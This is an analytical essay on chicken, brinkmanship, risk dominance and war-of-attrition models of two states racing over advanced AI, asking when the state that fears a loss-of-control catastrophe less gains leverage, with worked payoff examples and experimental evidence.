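# Chicken and brinkmanship models of AI rivalry when one state fears catastrophe less

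## Chicken, brinkmanship and what it means to fear a disaster less

Chicken is a two-player game in which each side wants the other to back down, but both get their worst result if neither does. It is named after a dare in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses face. During the Cold War, writers on nuclear strategy adopted the game along with the related idea of brinkmanship, in which two states compete by raising a shared risk of disaster until one backs down or the disaster happens. Researchers now apply both ideas to states that compete over advanced AI, where the shared disaster is usually loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside effective human control, with catastrophic results for all states.

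Two governments may disagree about how likely such a disaster is, or how bad it would be. The less worried government might be harder to intimidate and so get more of what it wants. But it might gain nothing, or make the disaster more likely for both.

### Chicken and two games close to it

Each state can hold out, which means continuing the contest, or back down, which means giving the rival what it wants. If only one state backs down, it loses s and its rival gains w. If both hold out, disaster follows, and each state loses d, the harm it perceives from the disaster. If both back down, neither gains or loses anything. In the table, state A's payoff comes first in each cell.

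| | B holds out | B backs down |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds out** | −d (A's), −d (B's) | w, −s |
| **A backs down** | −s, w | 0, 0 |

The game is chicken as long as w is above zero and d is larger than s for both states. If A expects B to hold out, it backs down, because losing s is better than losing d. If A expects B to back down, it holds out, because gaining w is better than gaining nothing. B reasons in the same way. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which A prevails and one in which B does. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone. Chicken also has a third equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. The order of the payoffs does not determine which state will prevail.

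A small change in that order produces a different game. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, both common in writing on AI races, the players rank the same four outcomes in other orders.

| Game | One state's ranking, best to worst | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Prevail; both back down; back down alone; both hold out | One holds out and the other backs down (either way round) |
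| Prisoner's dilemma | Prevail; both back down; both hold out; back down alone | Both hold out |
| Stag hunt | Both back down; prevail; both hold out; back down alone | Both back down, or both hold out |

Sources disagree about which game describes an AI race. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by holding out whatever its rival does, so both hold out, although both would prefer that neither did. In the stag hunt, each state would rather stop if it could trust the other to stop too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, calls this a trust dilemma and argues that such a race has this form. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, instead pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma. It pairs brinkmanship with chicken and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt.

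Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the order of the two worst outcomes. A state is playing chicken if it would rather lose to its rival than share in the disaster. That seems a fair assumption for an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using chips to enforce AI agreements, instead models defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, but concedes that states "would likely prefer to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs". The assumption that states would prefer defeat is a judgment about governments, unsupported by evidence from any government. It is also weaker if the disaster is smaller, or if a state doubts that holding out would cause it.

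### The threat that leaves something to chance

To win at chicken, a state has to convince its rival that it will hold out, even though that means ruin if the rival holds out too. The chicken table does not explain why the rival would believe this. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes the problem for two nuclear powers, each able to destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Neither can credibly threaten an act that ends in its own destruction, so it is hard to see why either should have any influence over the other. Barash, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, gives the example of a police officer who threatens to blow up himself, a bank robber and the whole city unless the robber stops.

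Making the threat vaguer does not help. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, pointed out that a state that says it *may* act admits that the decision is still its own, and its rival can guess what it will decide when the moment comes. His solution was for the threatener to give up control over the last step. A state cannot credibly promise to cause a disaster, but it can start something that might end in one whether or not anybody wants it to, which he called the "threat that leaves something to chance". If one person in a rowing boat says "row, or I'll drown us both", the other will not believe it, but if he starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row because it might tip over by accident.

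Schelling's best-known illustration of brinkmanship has two climbers tied to one rope. In Barash's retelling, they are quarreling at the edge of a crevasse, and one wants to force the other to give in. Threatening to jump wouldn't work, because she would die too. But she can move closer to the edge and hop about, so that a gust of wind or a lost footing could take them both down. This creates a real danger without her having to claim that she wants to die. Schelling insisted that the brink in such a contest is a curved slope that gets steeper toward the chasm, not a cliff edge where a person can stand firmly, look down and decide whether to jump. Nobody on the slope knows quite how likely they are to slip with the next step.

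The slope matters because the threat works only if it can create some risk of disaster without making disaster certain. Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver speeds up and demands that the hitchhiker throw the gun out of the window. This can work because the chance of a crash rises gradually with speed. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid at sixty, the driver would never go to sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it. The purest version of the threat is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner cannot switch it off until the rival complies, so the owner never has to choose war.

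No government owns such a box, but Schelling claimed that governments in a crisis resemble one more than they like to admit. They act on incomplete warnings, they delegate authority to people who may judge differently, and their hurried decisions can depend on who happens to be in the room. He also noted that the threat remains credible even when luck prevents disaster. A state that provokes a crisis and avoids war has little more reason to think the next crisis safe than a survivor of one round of Russian roulette has to think the next round safe.

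Powell describes a contest in which each side repeatedly decides whether to quit or to hang on a little longer at somewhat greater risk. Both sides may hate the danger and still stay in. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) model the Cuban missile crisis this way, as a game of chicken played out over time, and their numbers suggest that it came very close to the brink.

### A disaster that falls on both, and on which they may disagree

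An AI race has something like Schelling's slope built into it. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats safety and speed as a trade-off. Checks on a system's abilities and staged releases slow a developer down but lower the chance that it loses control. A state that skips them moves faster and accepts more risk, for itself and for everyone else. In the model, a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

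They call uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and the rival, and they contrast it with nuclear weapons. But all-out nuclear war between two well-armed states would also ruin both, and Schelling's argument depends on that. The clearer difference is that a nuclear weapon harms the rival first and retaliation then makes the harm mutual, while a system that escapes its developer's control can harm the developer without any retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state in a race to artificial general intelligence cannot reduce the danger by backing down.

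AI also leaves far more room for disagreement than nuclear weapons did. By 1960 both superpowers had tested nuclear weapons and had a fair idea of what a large war would do to them. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about the risk. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers cited by Roussel and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the measure, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome of that magnitude, so about half or more thought it less likely. The survey covered researchers, not governments, but two governments that listen to different advisers could plausibly reach very different conclusions. Roussel and colleagues note that states act on how bad they believe a disaster would be, whatever the reality. Their model nevertheless uses a single number for that harm, while the case of interest here is two states whose numbers differ.

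### Less likely or less bad

A state can fear a disaster less because it thinks the disaster less likely or less harmful. A government whose engineers assure it that they can control their systems will think disaster less likely, while one that expects its own institutions to survive, or cares little about losses beyond the next few years, will count the harm as smaller. Perceived expected harm is the believed probability multiplied by the believed harm, so a reduction in one can to some extent substitute for a reduction in the other. Schelling made a similar point about threats, that attaching a probability to a punishment has much the same effect as scaling the punishment down.

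If one state believes that a step in a race carries a 10 percent risk of a disaster with a loss of 19, its perceived expected loss is 1.9. A second state accepts the 10 percent risk but puts the loss at 10, so its perceived expected loss is 1.0. A third state agrees that the loss would be 19 but thinks the risk is only about 5.3 percent, so its perceived expected loss is also about 1.0.

The second and third states still differ. The third expects to survive and collect its gains about 95 percent of the time, against 90 percent for the second, so it has slightly more reason to go on. A failed safety test, a serious accident or evidence shared by a rival could raise the third state's estimate of the risk. It would have much less effect on the second, which already accepts the higher probability and simply minds the outcome less. Differing probabilities also complicate brinkmanship, because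 one side may see a step as a 10 percent risk and the other as a 5 percent risk, leaving them with no common measure of how close they are to disaster.

The less fearful state may be right or wrong in either case. It may know something its rival doesn't, or it may have ignored good warnings. It acts in the contest on its own estimate of the risk, whether or not that estimate matches the true probability of disaster that both states face.

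### Two states and a prize

In this example, states A and B compete for the same prize. For both, w = 1 and s = 1, so losing is as bad as winning is good. A puts the harm from disaster at 19 and B puts it at 10, but they agree on the probabilities. These numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of what any government believes.

| | B holds out | B backs down |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds out** | −19, −10 | 1, −1 |
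| **A backs down** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The cost of catastrophe is measured against the value of a safe win, which is set at 1, as Roussel and colleagues also do. A cost of 19 means that A would be indifferent between leaving things as they are and taking a gamble with a 1 in 20 chance of disaster and a 19 in 20 chance of winning outright. B would be indifferent at a 1 in 11 chance of disaster. A state that must otherwise back down, and so lose s, would accept worse odds. Its resolve, R, is the largest risk of disaster it would accept if it were otherwise sure to prevail, and equals (w + s)/(w + d).

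Each state's payoffs are measured in units of its own prize, so the figures 19 and 10 mean that the disaster outweighs the prize by more for A than for B, not that A would suffer nearly twice as much. A state that feared the disaster as much as A does, but cared nearly twice as much about winning and about not losing, would have the same payoffs as B. An outside observer can therefore find it hard to tell low fear from strong ambition. The example assumes that the gap comes only from a difference in fear.

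Powell argues that a state will accept less risk the more catastrophic it expects the outcome to be if events go out of control, which is a reason to expect the difference to favor B. B has leverage, in the sense used here, if it obtains a better outcome or a larger share because it fears the disaster less, all else equal. The remaining questions are whether B has any leverage, how much, and how far the answer depends on what A and B know about each other and on whether backing down makes either of them safer.

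## One-shot chicken: when lower fear wins and when it backfires

In the table for states A and B, disaster is certain if both hold out, but an AI race that neither side gives up might not always end in disaster. If disaster follows with probability q when both hold out, and the contest otherwise ends in a standoff worth 0 to each, a state's expected payoff when both hold out is −qd instead of −d. Each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, so neither can test its rival by raising the risk in small steps.

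### Three bands of risk

If its rival holds out, a state loses qd by holding out too and s by backing down, so it does better to hold out when qd is below s. If the rival backs down, the state does better to hold out because it gains w. A state for which qd is below s therefore holds out whatever its rival does. In the example s = 1, so A does this when q is below 1/19, or about 5.3 percent, and B does it when q is below 1/10.

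| Risk of disaster if both hold out (q) | A's best reply if B holds out | B's best reply if A holds out | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5.3% | Hold out | Hold out | Both hold out |
| 5.3% to 10% | Back down | Hold out | B prevails |
| Above 10% | Back down | Back down | Chicken: either may prevail |

In the lowest band of risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 4 percent risk, both states hold out, with an expected loss of 0.76 for A and 0.40 for B. B fears catastrophe less than A does, but this gives B no leverage because A still doesn't concede.

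Lower fear is decisive in the middle band. At an 8 percent risk, A would lose 1.52 on average if both held out, so it would rather back down and lose 1. B would lose only 0.80, so it holds out. If A knows B will hold out, it backs down, and B gains the prize without a disaster. If B feared the disaster as much as A does, the game would be chicken for both at this risk, and B could not count on winning. The result is the same if both put the harm at 19 but A believes the risk is 8 percent and B believes it is 4 percent.

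B's advantage in this band depends on A knowing that B fears catastrophe less. If A thinks B is equally afraid, A may hold out in the hope that B will give way. B's lower fear then exposes both states to the 8 percent risk of disaster and gains B nothing.

The band can also be very narrow. It runs from s/d for the more fearful state to s/d for the less fearful one, so it shrinks as both values of d grow. If A put the harm at 1,900 and B at 1,000, B would still fear the disaster about half as much as A, but the band would cover only risks between roughly 0.05 and 0.1 percent. So two governments that both saw the disaster as close to extinction could disagree substantially about how bad it was and still be playing chicken at almost any risk worth worrying about.

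The AI race model of Roussel and colleagues has thresholds of the same kind. Each state will pause, even if its rival keeps racing, when it considers catastrophe bad enough. In a region they call "Subversion", the state in front pauses and the one behind races. As in the middle band, only one state pauses, but here both consider catastrophe equally bad. They behave differently because the leader has a good chance of winning anyway, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake a careful rival. So the model supports the idea that one state may stop alone, though in this region the reason is not a difference in fear.

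If q were set to their 15 percent risk, A and B would both be in the chicken band, with expected losses of 2.85 and 1.5 if both held out. At that risk, a state with s = 1 would hold out regardless of its rival's choice only if it judged the harm to be less than about 6.7 times the value of the prize.

### How lower fear can backfire

If the chance of disaster when both states hold out is above 10 percent, each would rather back down if it expects the other to hold out. The outcomes in which A prevails and in which B prevails are therefore both stable, and they remain so when B's cost of disaster falls from 19 to 10. If B is sure that A will hold out, B still prefers backing down, which loses 1, to holding out, which has an expected loss of more than 1. B gains nothing from its lower fear unless there is some further reason to expect one outcome over the other.

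In the third equilibrium, where both states choose at random, lower fear actually hurts B. Write d_A and d_B for the two states' costs of disaster, and let a be the probability that A holds out. B's expected payoffs are:

- if B holds out, (1 − a)w − aqd_B
- if B backs down, −as

B will leave its choice to chance only if these two payoffs are equal. Setting them equal and solving for a gives

a = w/(w + qd_B − s).

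A's probability of holding out depends on B's cost of disaster, not A's own, because A has to hold out just often enough to leave B indifferent between holding out and yielding. If B becomes less afraid, holding out becomes more attractive to it, so A must hold out more often to keep B indifferent. B's probability depends on A's cost in the same way, so it doesn't change when B's own fear falls.

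With q = 1, so that disaster is certain if both hold out, the example gives these figures:

| | B's cost is 19 | B's cost is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A holds out | 5.3% | 10.0% |
| B holds out | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| A prevails | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| B prevails | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Disaster | 0.28% | 0.53% |
| B's expected payoff | −0.053 | −0.100 |

B's lower fear nearly doubles the chance of disaster, from 1 in 361 to 1 in 190. It also makes A twice as likely as B to win, but A's expected payoff stays at −0.053.

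The same reversal occurs in the volunteer's dilemma, a game close to chicken in which everyone benefits if at least one player makes a sacrifice. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* credits Diekmann (1993) with showing that, in the equilibrium where all players randomize, those for whom volunteering is a greater sacrifice volunteer more often, although one would expect them to do so less.

There are good reasons to doubt that governments would behave like this. In the mixed equilibrium, B is indifferent between its two choices, so it has no reason to hold out 5.3 percent of the time rather than 50 percent. A government need not literally randomize, since it may decide for private reasons that look like chance to outsiders. But the probabilities must still be exactly right, and neither state has an incentive to make them so.

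The equilibrium also changes abruptly near the edge of the chicken band. At a risk of 10.1 percent, A would hold out 99 percent of the time, but at 9.9 percent B holds out whatever A does, so A always backs down. A slight drop in B's fear could have the same effect. A real government seems unlikely to react that way to a slightly less frightened rival.

### Choosing between the two outcomes

If the states do not choose at random, some other rule has to determine which of them prevails. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance, which compares how much the players stand to lose by departing from each equilibrium. *Risk dominance selects the leader* (Cabrales, García-Fontes and Motta, 2000) sets out the version for two players with two choices each, which multiplies the two players' losses for each equilibrium and selects the equilibrium with the larger product.

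With q = 1 again, in the outcome where B prevails, A would do 18 worse by holding out, because it would lose 19 instead of 1. B would do 1 worse by backing down, because it would get 0 instead of 1. The product of these two losses is 18. In the outcome where A prevails, A would do 1 worse by backing down, and B would do 9 worse by holding out, because it would lose 10 instead of 1. The product there is only 9, so the rule favors the outcome where B prevails.

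The rule reflects how confident each state must be that the other will back down before it holds out. A should hold out only if it thinks B is more than about 95 percent likely to back down, while B needs to be only 90 percent sure of A. If both are equally unsure about each other, B is more likely to meet its threshold. These thresholds leave a 1/19 and a 1/10 chance that the other state holds out, the same fractions as in the mixed equilibrium. In that equilibrium, 1/10 is how often A holds out. In this rule, it measures B's boldness, because it is the highest chance of A holding out that B can tolerate.

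Risk dominance, unlike the mixed equilibrium, is consistent with the middle band because it favors B more strongly as the risk falls toward the point where B would hold out regardless. The ratio of the two products is 2 to 1 when q is 100 percent, 3.7 to 1 when q is 15 percent, and about 11 to 1 when q is 11 percent.

Harsanyi and Selten defended their rule with axioms. According to Cabrales and colleagues, it is the only selection rule that gives the same answer when the players are relabeled, when the payoffs change without altering anyone's best replies, and when the chosen equilibrium becomes more attractive. Other theorists reached the same rule through models in which players adapt to past play and occasionally make mistakes. In some of these models, players spend most of their time at the risk-dominant equilibrium over the long run. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) found that this equilibrium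 is also the only one to survive when players are slightly unsure of the payoffs and cannot rule out that one choice is best whatever the other player does. Two governments that could only guess at q would be in a similar position, since neither could be certain that the risk was above 10 percent.

Still, this is a theory of what players will expect of each other. A should back down if it expects B to hold out, but the payoffs do not make that the only rational expectation.

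### What people do in experiments

The mixed equilibrium implies, oddly, that players respond to changes in their rival's payoffs but not to changes in their own. Researchers have tested this in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match, the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium is mixed. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (Leng, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes a robust finding that, contrary to the prediction, players' choices depend heavily on the size of their own payoffs. By analogy, a player who feared a collision less would hold out more often.

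Cabrales and colleagues tested a case much closer to that of A and B by having undergraduates in Barcelona play a two-choice game that, they note, some writers call chicken. Over 25 or 30 rounds, each player kept the same role but met a randomly chosen, anonymous opponent every time. Everyone could see both sides' payoffs. In most sessions, players earned points toward a chance at a cash prize, a method meant to keep their attitude to risk from affecting the result. The six versions of the game ranged from one with equal payoffs to one in which a collision hurt one side far more than the other.

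In the most unequal version, a player on the favored side who faced a determined opponent earned 364 points by yielding and 327 by holding out, so a collision left that player 37 points worse off than yielding. For the other side, the difference was 180 points. The table gives the share of games that ended in each way. The ratios in its left column, calculated from the payoffs, show how strongly risk dominance points to a win for the favored side.

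| Ratio of products | Favored side prevails | Rival prevails | Both hold out | Both back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (equal payoffs) | 14.7% | 42.7% | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| 1.3 | 26.8% | 28.3% | 31.7% | 13.4% |
| 1.8 | 40.0% | 11.1% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| 2.6 | 41.9% | 13.1% | 33.9% | 11.1% |
| 4.1 | 44.8% | 16.3% | 26.9% | 12.0% |
| 8.0 | 72.5% | 1.8% | 20.5% | 5.2% |

In the most unequal game, the favored side held out 93 percent of the time and its rival 22 percent. The mixed equilibrium for the same payoffs predicts the opposite pattern, with the favored side holding out 45 percent of the time and the rival 87 percent.

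The running example, with a ratio of 2 when disaster is certain, falls between the third and fourth rows. In those rows the favored side won three or four times as often as its rival, but it won only about 40 percent of all games, and about a third ended in a collision. At a ratio of 1.3 it had no advantage. The disadvantaged players held out more than 40 percent of the time in every version but the last. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that some were punishing the favored side or trying to teach it to give way. In the row with equal payoffs, which comes from a single session, one side won nearly three times as often as the other, so some of the differences between rows may be noise.

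Another weakness is that the favored side also had more to gain, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of lower fear. In the most unequal game, holding out against a player who yielded was worth an extra 244 points to the favored side and 149 to its rival.

*Beyond Hawks and Doves* (Bigoni, Blazquez De Paz and Le Coq, 2024) avoided that problem. Its 432 participants in Bologna played one of three versions of a game with eleven choices, ranging from very aggressive to fully accommodating, over five cycles of 15 rounds. In the unequal version, a "strong" player facing a fully aggressive opponent earned 35 points by giving way and about 6 by fighting, while a weak player earned 13 and about 4. The strong side therefore had more to lose from a fight, and it also had more to gain from winning.

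The weak side prevailed. The strong players were the more accommodating group in 96.7 percent of cycles, compared with 47.8 percent for players in the same role when payoffs were equal. By the end, players reached one of the stable outcomes 45.8 percent of the time in the unequal game and 24.2 percent of the time in the equal one. If we consider only the two extreme choices, risk dominance favors the weak side by about two and a half to one, close to the ratio in the running example.

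Bigoni and colleagues offer another explanation, though. The points were split 65 to 35 if the weak side won and 87 to 13 if the strong side won. Players who disliked inequality, or who simply noticed the more even split, had a reason to settle on a win for the weak side. That reason might matter little between governments.

Both experiments also let players learn over many rounds, which a one-shot contest does not. In the Bologna game, the strong players took time to adjust. In Barcelona, when the gap was largest, the favored side already won 71 percent of first-round games, and the rest were collisions. But at ratios of 1.3 and 1.8, the disadvantaged side won more first-round games, 40 percent to 15 percent. The groups were small, but these results give little reason to think that a modest difference in fear would show up in a first encounter.

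Players sometimes behave as the mixed equilibrium requires. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* had people play a version of chicken with equal payoffs continuously for two minutes at a time. When everyone belonged to one pool, play settled close to the mixed equilibrium. When the same people were split into two groups, each playing only against the other, they moved toward an outcome in which one group dominated. The two-group arrangement is closer to a contest between two particular states, which know who they are and whom they face.

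Evidence from other games gives risk dominance weaker support. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. Players chose the cooperative action more often when it was risk dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for efficient play. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports a game in which one equilibrium was both risk dominant and better for everybody, yet only half the players chose the strategy that led to it. Risk dominance seems to predict fairly well which way a difference in fear will push people, but it is a poor guide to what any one pair of players will do.

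### Moving first

Two players can use a difference in fear to work out which of them should yield, but they can also use outside advice. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had a third party privately recommend a choice to each player in a game of chicken. Players generally followed the advice when doing so was in their interest as long as the other player did too, and when it left them better off than the game's ordinary equilibria. A player can also settle the matter alone by choosing early and visibly.

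Suppose A can irreversibly commit to holding out, and B sees this before choosing. At a 15 percent risk of disaster, B loses 1 by backing down and 1.5 on average by holding out, so it backs down. A prevails although it fears the disaster nearly twice as much. If B moves first, B prevails, and it would do so even if it stood to lose 19 in a disaster. Anywhere in the chicken band, the first mover wins regardless of the difference in fear.

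In the middle band, it doesn't matter which state moves first. At an 8 percent risk, B's expected loss from holding out against a committed A is only 0.80, which is better than backing down. A would then face an expected loss of 1.52, when it could have lost only 1 by yielding. The more fearful state can win by moving first only if its rival is still afraid enough to give way.

Making a choice irreversible is the difficult part. The New Statesman mentions the driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a man who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Once the seller knows about the bet, the most he can get is $16,000. Schelling also mentions that England once treated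 buying off pirates who threatened the coast as a grave offense. Both commitments work by penalizing the person who backs down.

In the running example, at a 15 percent risk, A loses 2.85 on average if both hold out and 1 if it backs down. A penalty of more than 1.85 for backing down would therefore make A hold out whatever B did. B, seeing this, would yield, and A would never incur the penalty. But B could bind itself in the same way with a penalty of just over 0.5. Lower fear helps B here because a smaller penalty is enough to commit it, but it doesn't help if A has already committed itself.

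Such commitments can fail. The seller might pay the third party to release the buyer from his bet, and a government that has bound itself by law may be able to repeal the law. The rival also has to learn of the commitment before making its own. Schelling imagined two bargainers who can bind themselves only by signed letters. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving both stuck with incompatible positions. He noted that a party known to be unable to receive messages may have an advantage, since news of the other's commitment cannot deter it from making its own.

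This delay makes lower fear matter somewhat more again. Suppose each state must either bind itself or back down without knowing whether its rival has already bound itself. At a 15 percent risk of disaster if both are bound, A should bind itself only if it thinks the chance that B has done so is below about 35 percent, while B's limit is about 67 percent. B can therefore choose to bind itself when it is much less sure that A hasn't, but if A already has, neither can back down and both face the 15 percent risk.

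## Brinkmanship when each side knows the other's fear

Brinkmanship lets each state accept risk a little at a time, whereas in one-shot chicken it must accept all of the risk or none. Suppose for now that the two states know each other's payoffs, so A knows that B puts the harm from disaster at 10, and B knows that A puts it at 19.

### How much risk each state would run

Powell derives the formula for resolve from the choice between running a risk and backing down. Suppose that a state could be sure of winning by running a risk r. With probability 1 − r it escapes disaster and gains w, and with probability r it loses d. Backing down would cost it s for certain. It prefers to run the risk as long as

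w(1 − r) − dr ≥ −s.

Rearranging gives r(w + d) ≤ w + s, so the largest acceptable risk is

R = (w + s)/(w + d).

For A this is 2/20, or 10 percent, and for B it is 2/11, or about 18.2 percent. Both are nearly twice the one-shot game's thresholds of 5.3 and 10 percent. In that game, a state that held out against a determined rival could at best get a standoff, but here it gets the prize.

Dixit and colleagues describe brinkmanship as creating a risk that is too great for the rival to accept but not too great for the state that creates it. Any risk between 10 and 18.2 percent fits that description for B, but no risk does for A, because A's limit is lower than B's.

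B's figure depends on what B believes. If B would really lose 19 in a disaster, then it acts as though its resolve were 18.2 percent when its true losses justify only 10 percent. Powell, writing about missile defense, calls the resolve a state acts on once the defense has lowered its expected loss "effective resolve."

### Trading probability against cost

B might instead agree that a disaster would mean a loss of 19 but think it less likely. To compare the two kinds of optimism, suppose disaster has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not happened yet, its chance of happening in the next short interval is always the same. At a rate of λ per month, the chance of escaping disaster for t months is e^(−λt). A state that thinks the rate is only a fraction θ of its true value puts that chance at e^(−θλt), which is the true chance raised to the power θ.

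Such a state stays in until the chance of escape, as it sees it, has fallen to 1 − R. By then the true chance of escape is (1 − R)^(1/θ), so the risk it has really accepted is

1 − (1 − R)^(1/θ).

If the true hazard is 1 percent a month, a state with A's resolve would stay in for about ten and a half months to be sure of winning. If it thought the hazard was half that, it would stay for 21 months and run a true risk of 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If it judged the hazard correctly but put the harm at 9.5, half the true value, its resolve would be 2/10.5, also about 19 percent. Underestimating the hazard and underestimating the harm have nearly the same effect until the errors become very large.

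| Fraction of the true value that the state believes in | True risk accepted if the hazard is understated | True risk accepted if the harm is understated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1/2 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 1/4 | 34.4% | 34.8% |
| 1/10 | 65.1% | 69.0% |
| 1/19 | 86.5% | 100% |

In the last row, the state that understates the harm puts the harm of a disaster at 1, the same as losing, so it would accept any risk. The state that understates the hazard still regards disaster as terrible and would eventually stop. The running example is far from this extreme. B's belief that the harm is 10, when A puts it at 19, has the same effect on B's resolve as believing that the hazard is about 52 percent of A's estimate.

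### An auction paid in risk

Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which states bid risk instead of money. In an all-pay auction, the losers pay as well as the winner, and in a second-price auction, the price is the second-highest bid. Brinkmanship combines these rules. The state willing to hold out longer wins, but the contest ends when the other gives up, so both states run the risk that the loser was willing to run.

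If A would stay in until the total risk of disaster reached 3 percent, and B until it reached 7 percent, A would quit first and both would have run a 3 percent risk. B's willingness to go to 7 percent would have exposed it to no extra risk. A's expected loss would be 0.57 from the chance of disaster and 0.97 from giving way afterward, or 1.54 in all, compared with 1 if it had given way at the start.

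Powell concludes from this that there is no crisis when both states know which of them is more resolute, even if they don't know each other's exact limits. The less resolute state expects its rival to outbid it, so it never bids. Crises arise only when each state thinks it may be the more resolute one. His example is a small nuclear power whose government is fighting for its survival. Such a government would usually run more risk to stay in power than the United States would to remove it, so he expects the United States to be deterred from trying.

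In the running example, B would get its way without any confrontation, and would not have to be reckless or take any risk. Powell objects to scholars who read brinkmanship as a theory of leaders eager for danger. His result also means that past crises could be a poor guide to how much leverage lower fear brings, because the cases where it worked best would not have become crises.

The auction rules do not guarantee this result, however. Suppose B were convinced that A would go to 20 percent. B would have to exceed its limit of 18.2 percent to win, so it would bid nothing. A would then win without running any risk, even though its bid was twice the risk that the prize is worth to it. To rule this out, B needs some reason to think that A would give way if challenged.

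Powell argues that A must eventually give way because B can push the total risk past A's limit. But risk that A has already survived no longer counts toward that limit. If A's limit is 10 percent and it has survived a 9 percent risk, it is not left with a tolerance of only 1 percent. It faces a new choice, which depends on the danger still ahead. Whether A must eventually give way therefore depends on how the danger arrives.

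### Danger that comes in steps

Suppose states A and B take turns choosing whether to give way or take a step that risks disaster. A's first step carries a 4 percent risk. If neither gives way and no disaster occurs, B's next step carries an 8 percent risk, then A's carries 12 percent and B's 16 percent. Each figure is the risk of that step alone. If B takes the 16 percent step safely, A would have to take a still riskier one to continue.

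The table shows each state's expected payoff from a step in the best case, when its rival gives way immediately afterward. Giving way is worth −1 to either state.

| Risk of the step | A's best case | B's best case |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 8% | −0.60 | 0.12 |
| 12% | −1.40 | −0.32 |
| 16% | −2.20 | −0.76 |

A would accept a step of 4 or 8 percent if that would end the contest, but not one of 12 percent. B would accept any of the four. Both states can therefore reason backward from the last step. At 16 percent, B would go ahead, because A would certainly refuse anything larger. At 12 percent, A would give way. Knowing this, B would take the 8 percent step and expect to win, so A would gain nothing by taking the 4 percent step first. If A took that step and gave way at its next turn, it would lose about 3.1 on average, so it gives way at once and loses 1.

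B also wins if it has to take the first step. A must then take the 8 and 16 percent steps, and it would refuse the 16 percent one, while B would accept the 12 percent step in between. Since A again gains nothing by resisting, it does better to yield before B takes the 4 percent step and exposes it to that risk.

When both states fear catastrophe equally, the order of moves decides who wins. If both put the harm at 19, each would refuse the 12 percent step, and the state that moved first would be the one facing it. The first mover foresees this and gives way immediately. If B puts the harm at only 10, B wins whether it moves first or second. B's lower fear gives it leverage here without any risk of disaster, and neither state has to choose at random.

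B's advantage also depends on the size of the steps. If B put the harm at 17 instead of 10, its resolve would be 11.1 percent, and it too would refuse the 12 percent step. B would still be more resolute than A, but it would lose whenever it had to move first. The same problem arises when both states consider disaster close to extinction. If A put the harm at 1,900 and B at 1,000, their resolves would be about 0.1 and 0.2 percent, so neither would take even the 4 percent step, and whichever had to move first would give way. B's advantage would return only if the contest could advance in steps of a fraction of a percent.

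The outcome also depends on the states taking turns. If both chose simultaneously at every step, each step would be a small game of chicken, and B might always yield because it expected A never to yield. In the turn-based contest, A's threat to continue is empty because A has to accept the 12 percent risk before it can learn whether B will yield.

### Danger that builds steadily

An AI race may not have steps of this kind. Training runs and product launches are separate events, but a state might also accumulate risk gradually and be able to stop at any time. In that case, if the hazard is constant, A never reaches a point where continuing for another day is too dangerous in itself. If A thinks B might quit tomorrow, A has a reason to stay in the race until then, however long it has lasted.

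Game theorists call such a contest a war of attrition. Maynard Smith introduced it in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, according to *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988). Although both states know each other's payoffs fully, the game has several equilibria. In one, A quits immediately because it expects B never to quit. In another, the roles are reversed, and B quits immediately even though it fears catastrophe less.

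In a mixed equilibrium, which also exists, each state quits at a random time. For A to be willing either to wait or to quit, the expected gains and losses from waiting must balance. If disaster strikes while A waits, A loses 19 instead of the 1 it would lose by quitting, a difference of 18. If B quits first, A gains 1 instead of losing 1, a difference of 2. B must therefore be nine times as likely to quit in any short interval as disaster is to occur. B would do 9 worse in a disaster than by quitting, so by the same reasoning A must quit at 4.5 times the hazard rate.

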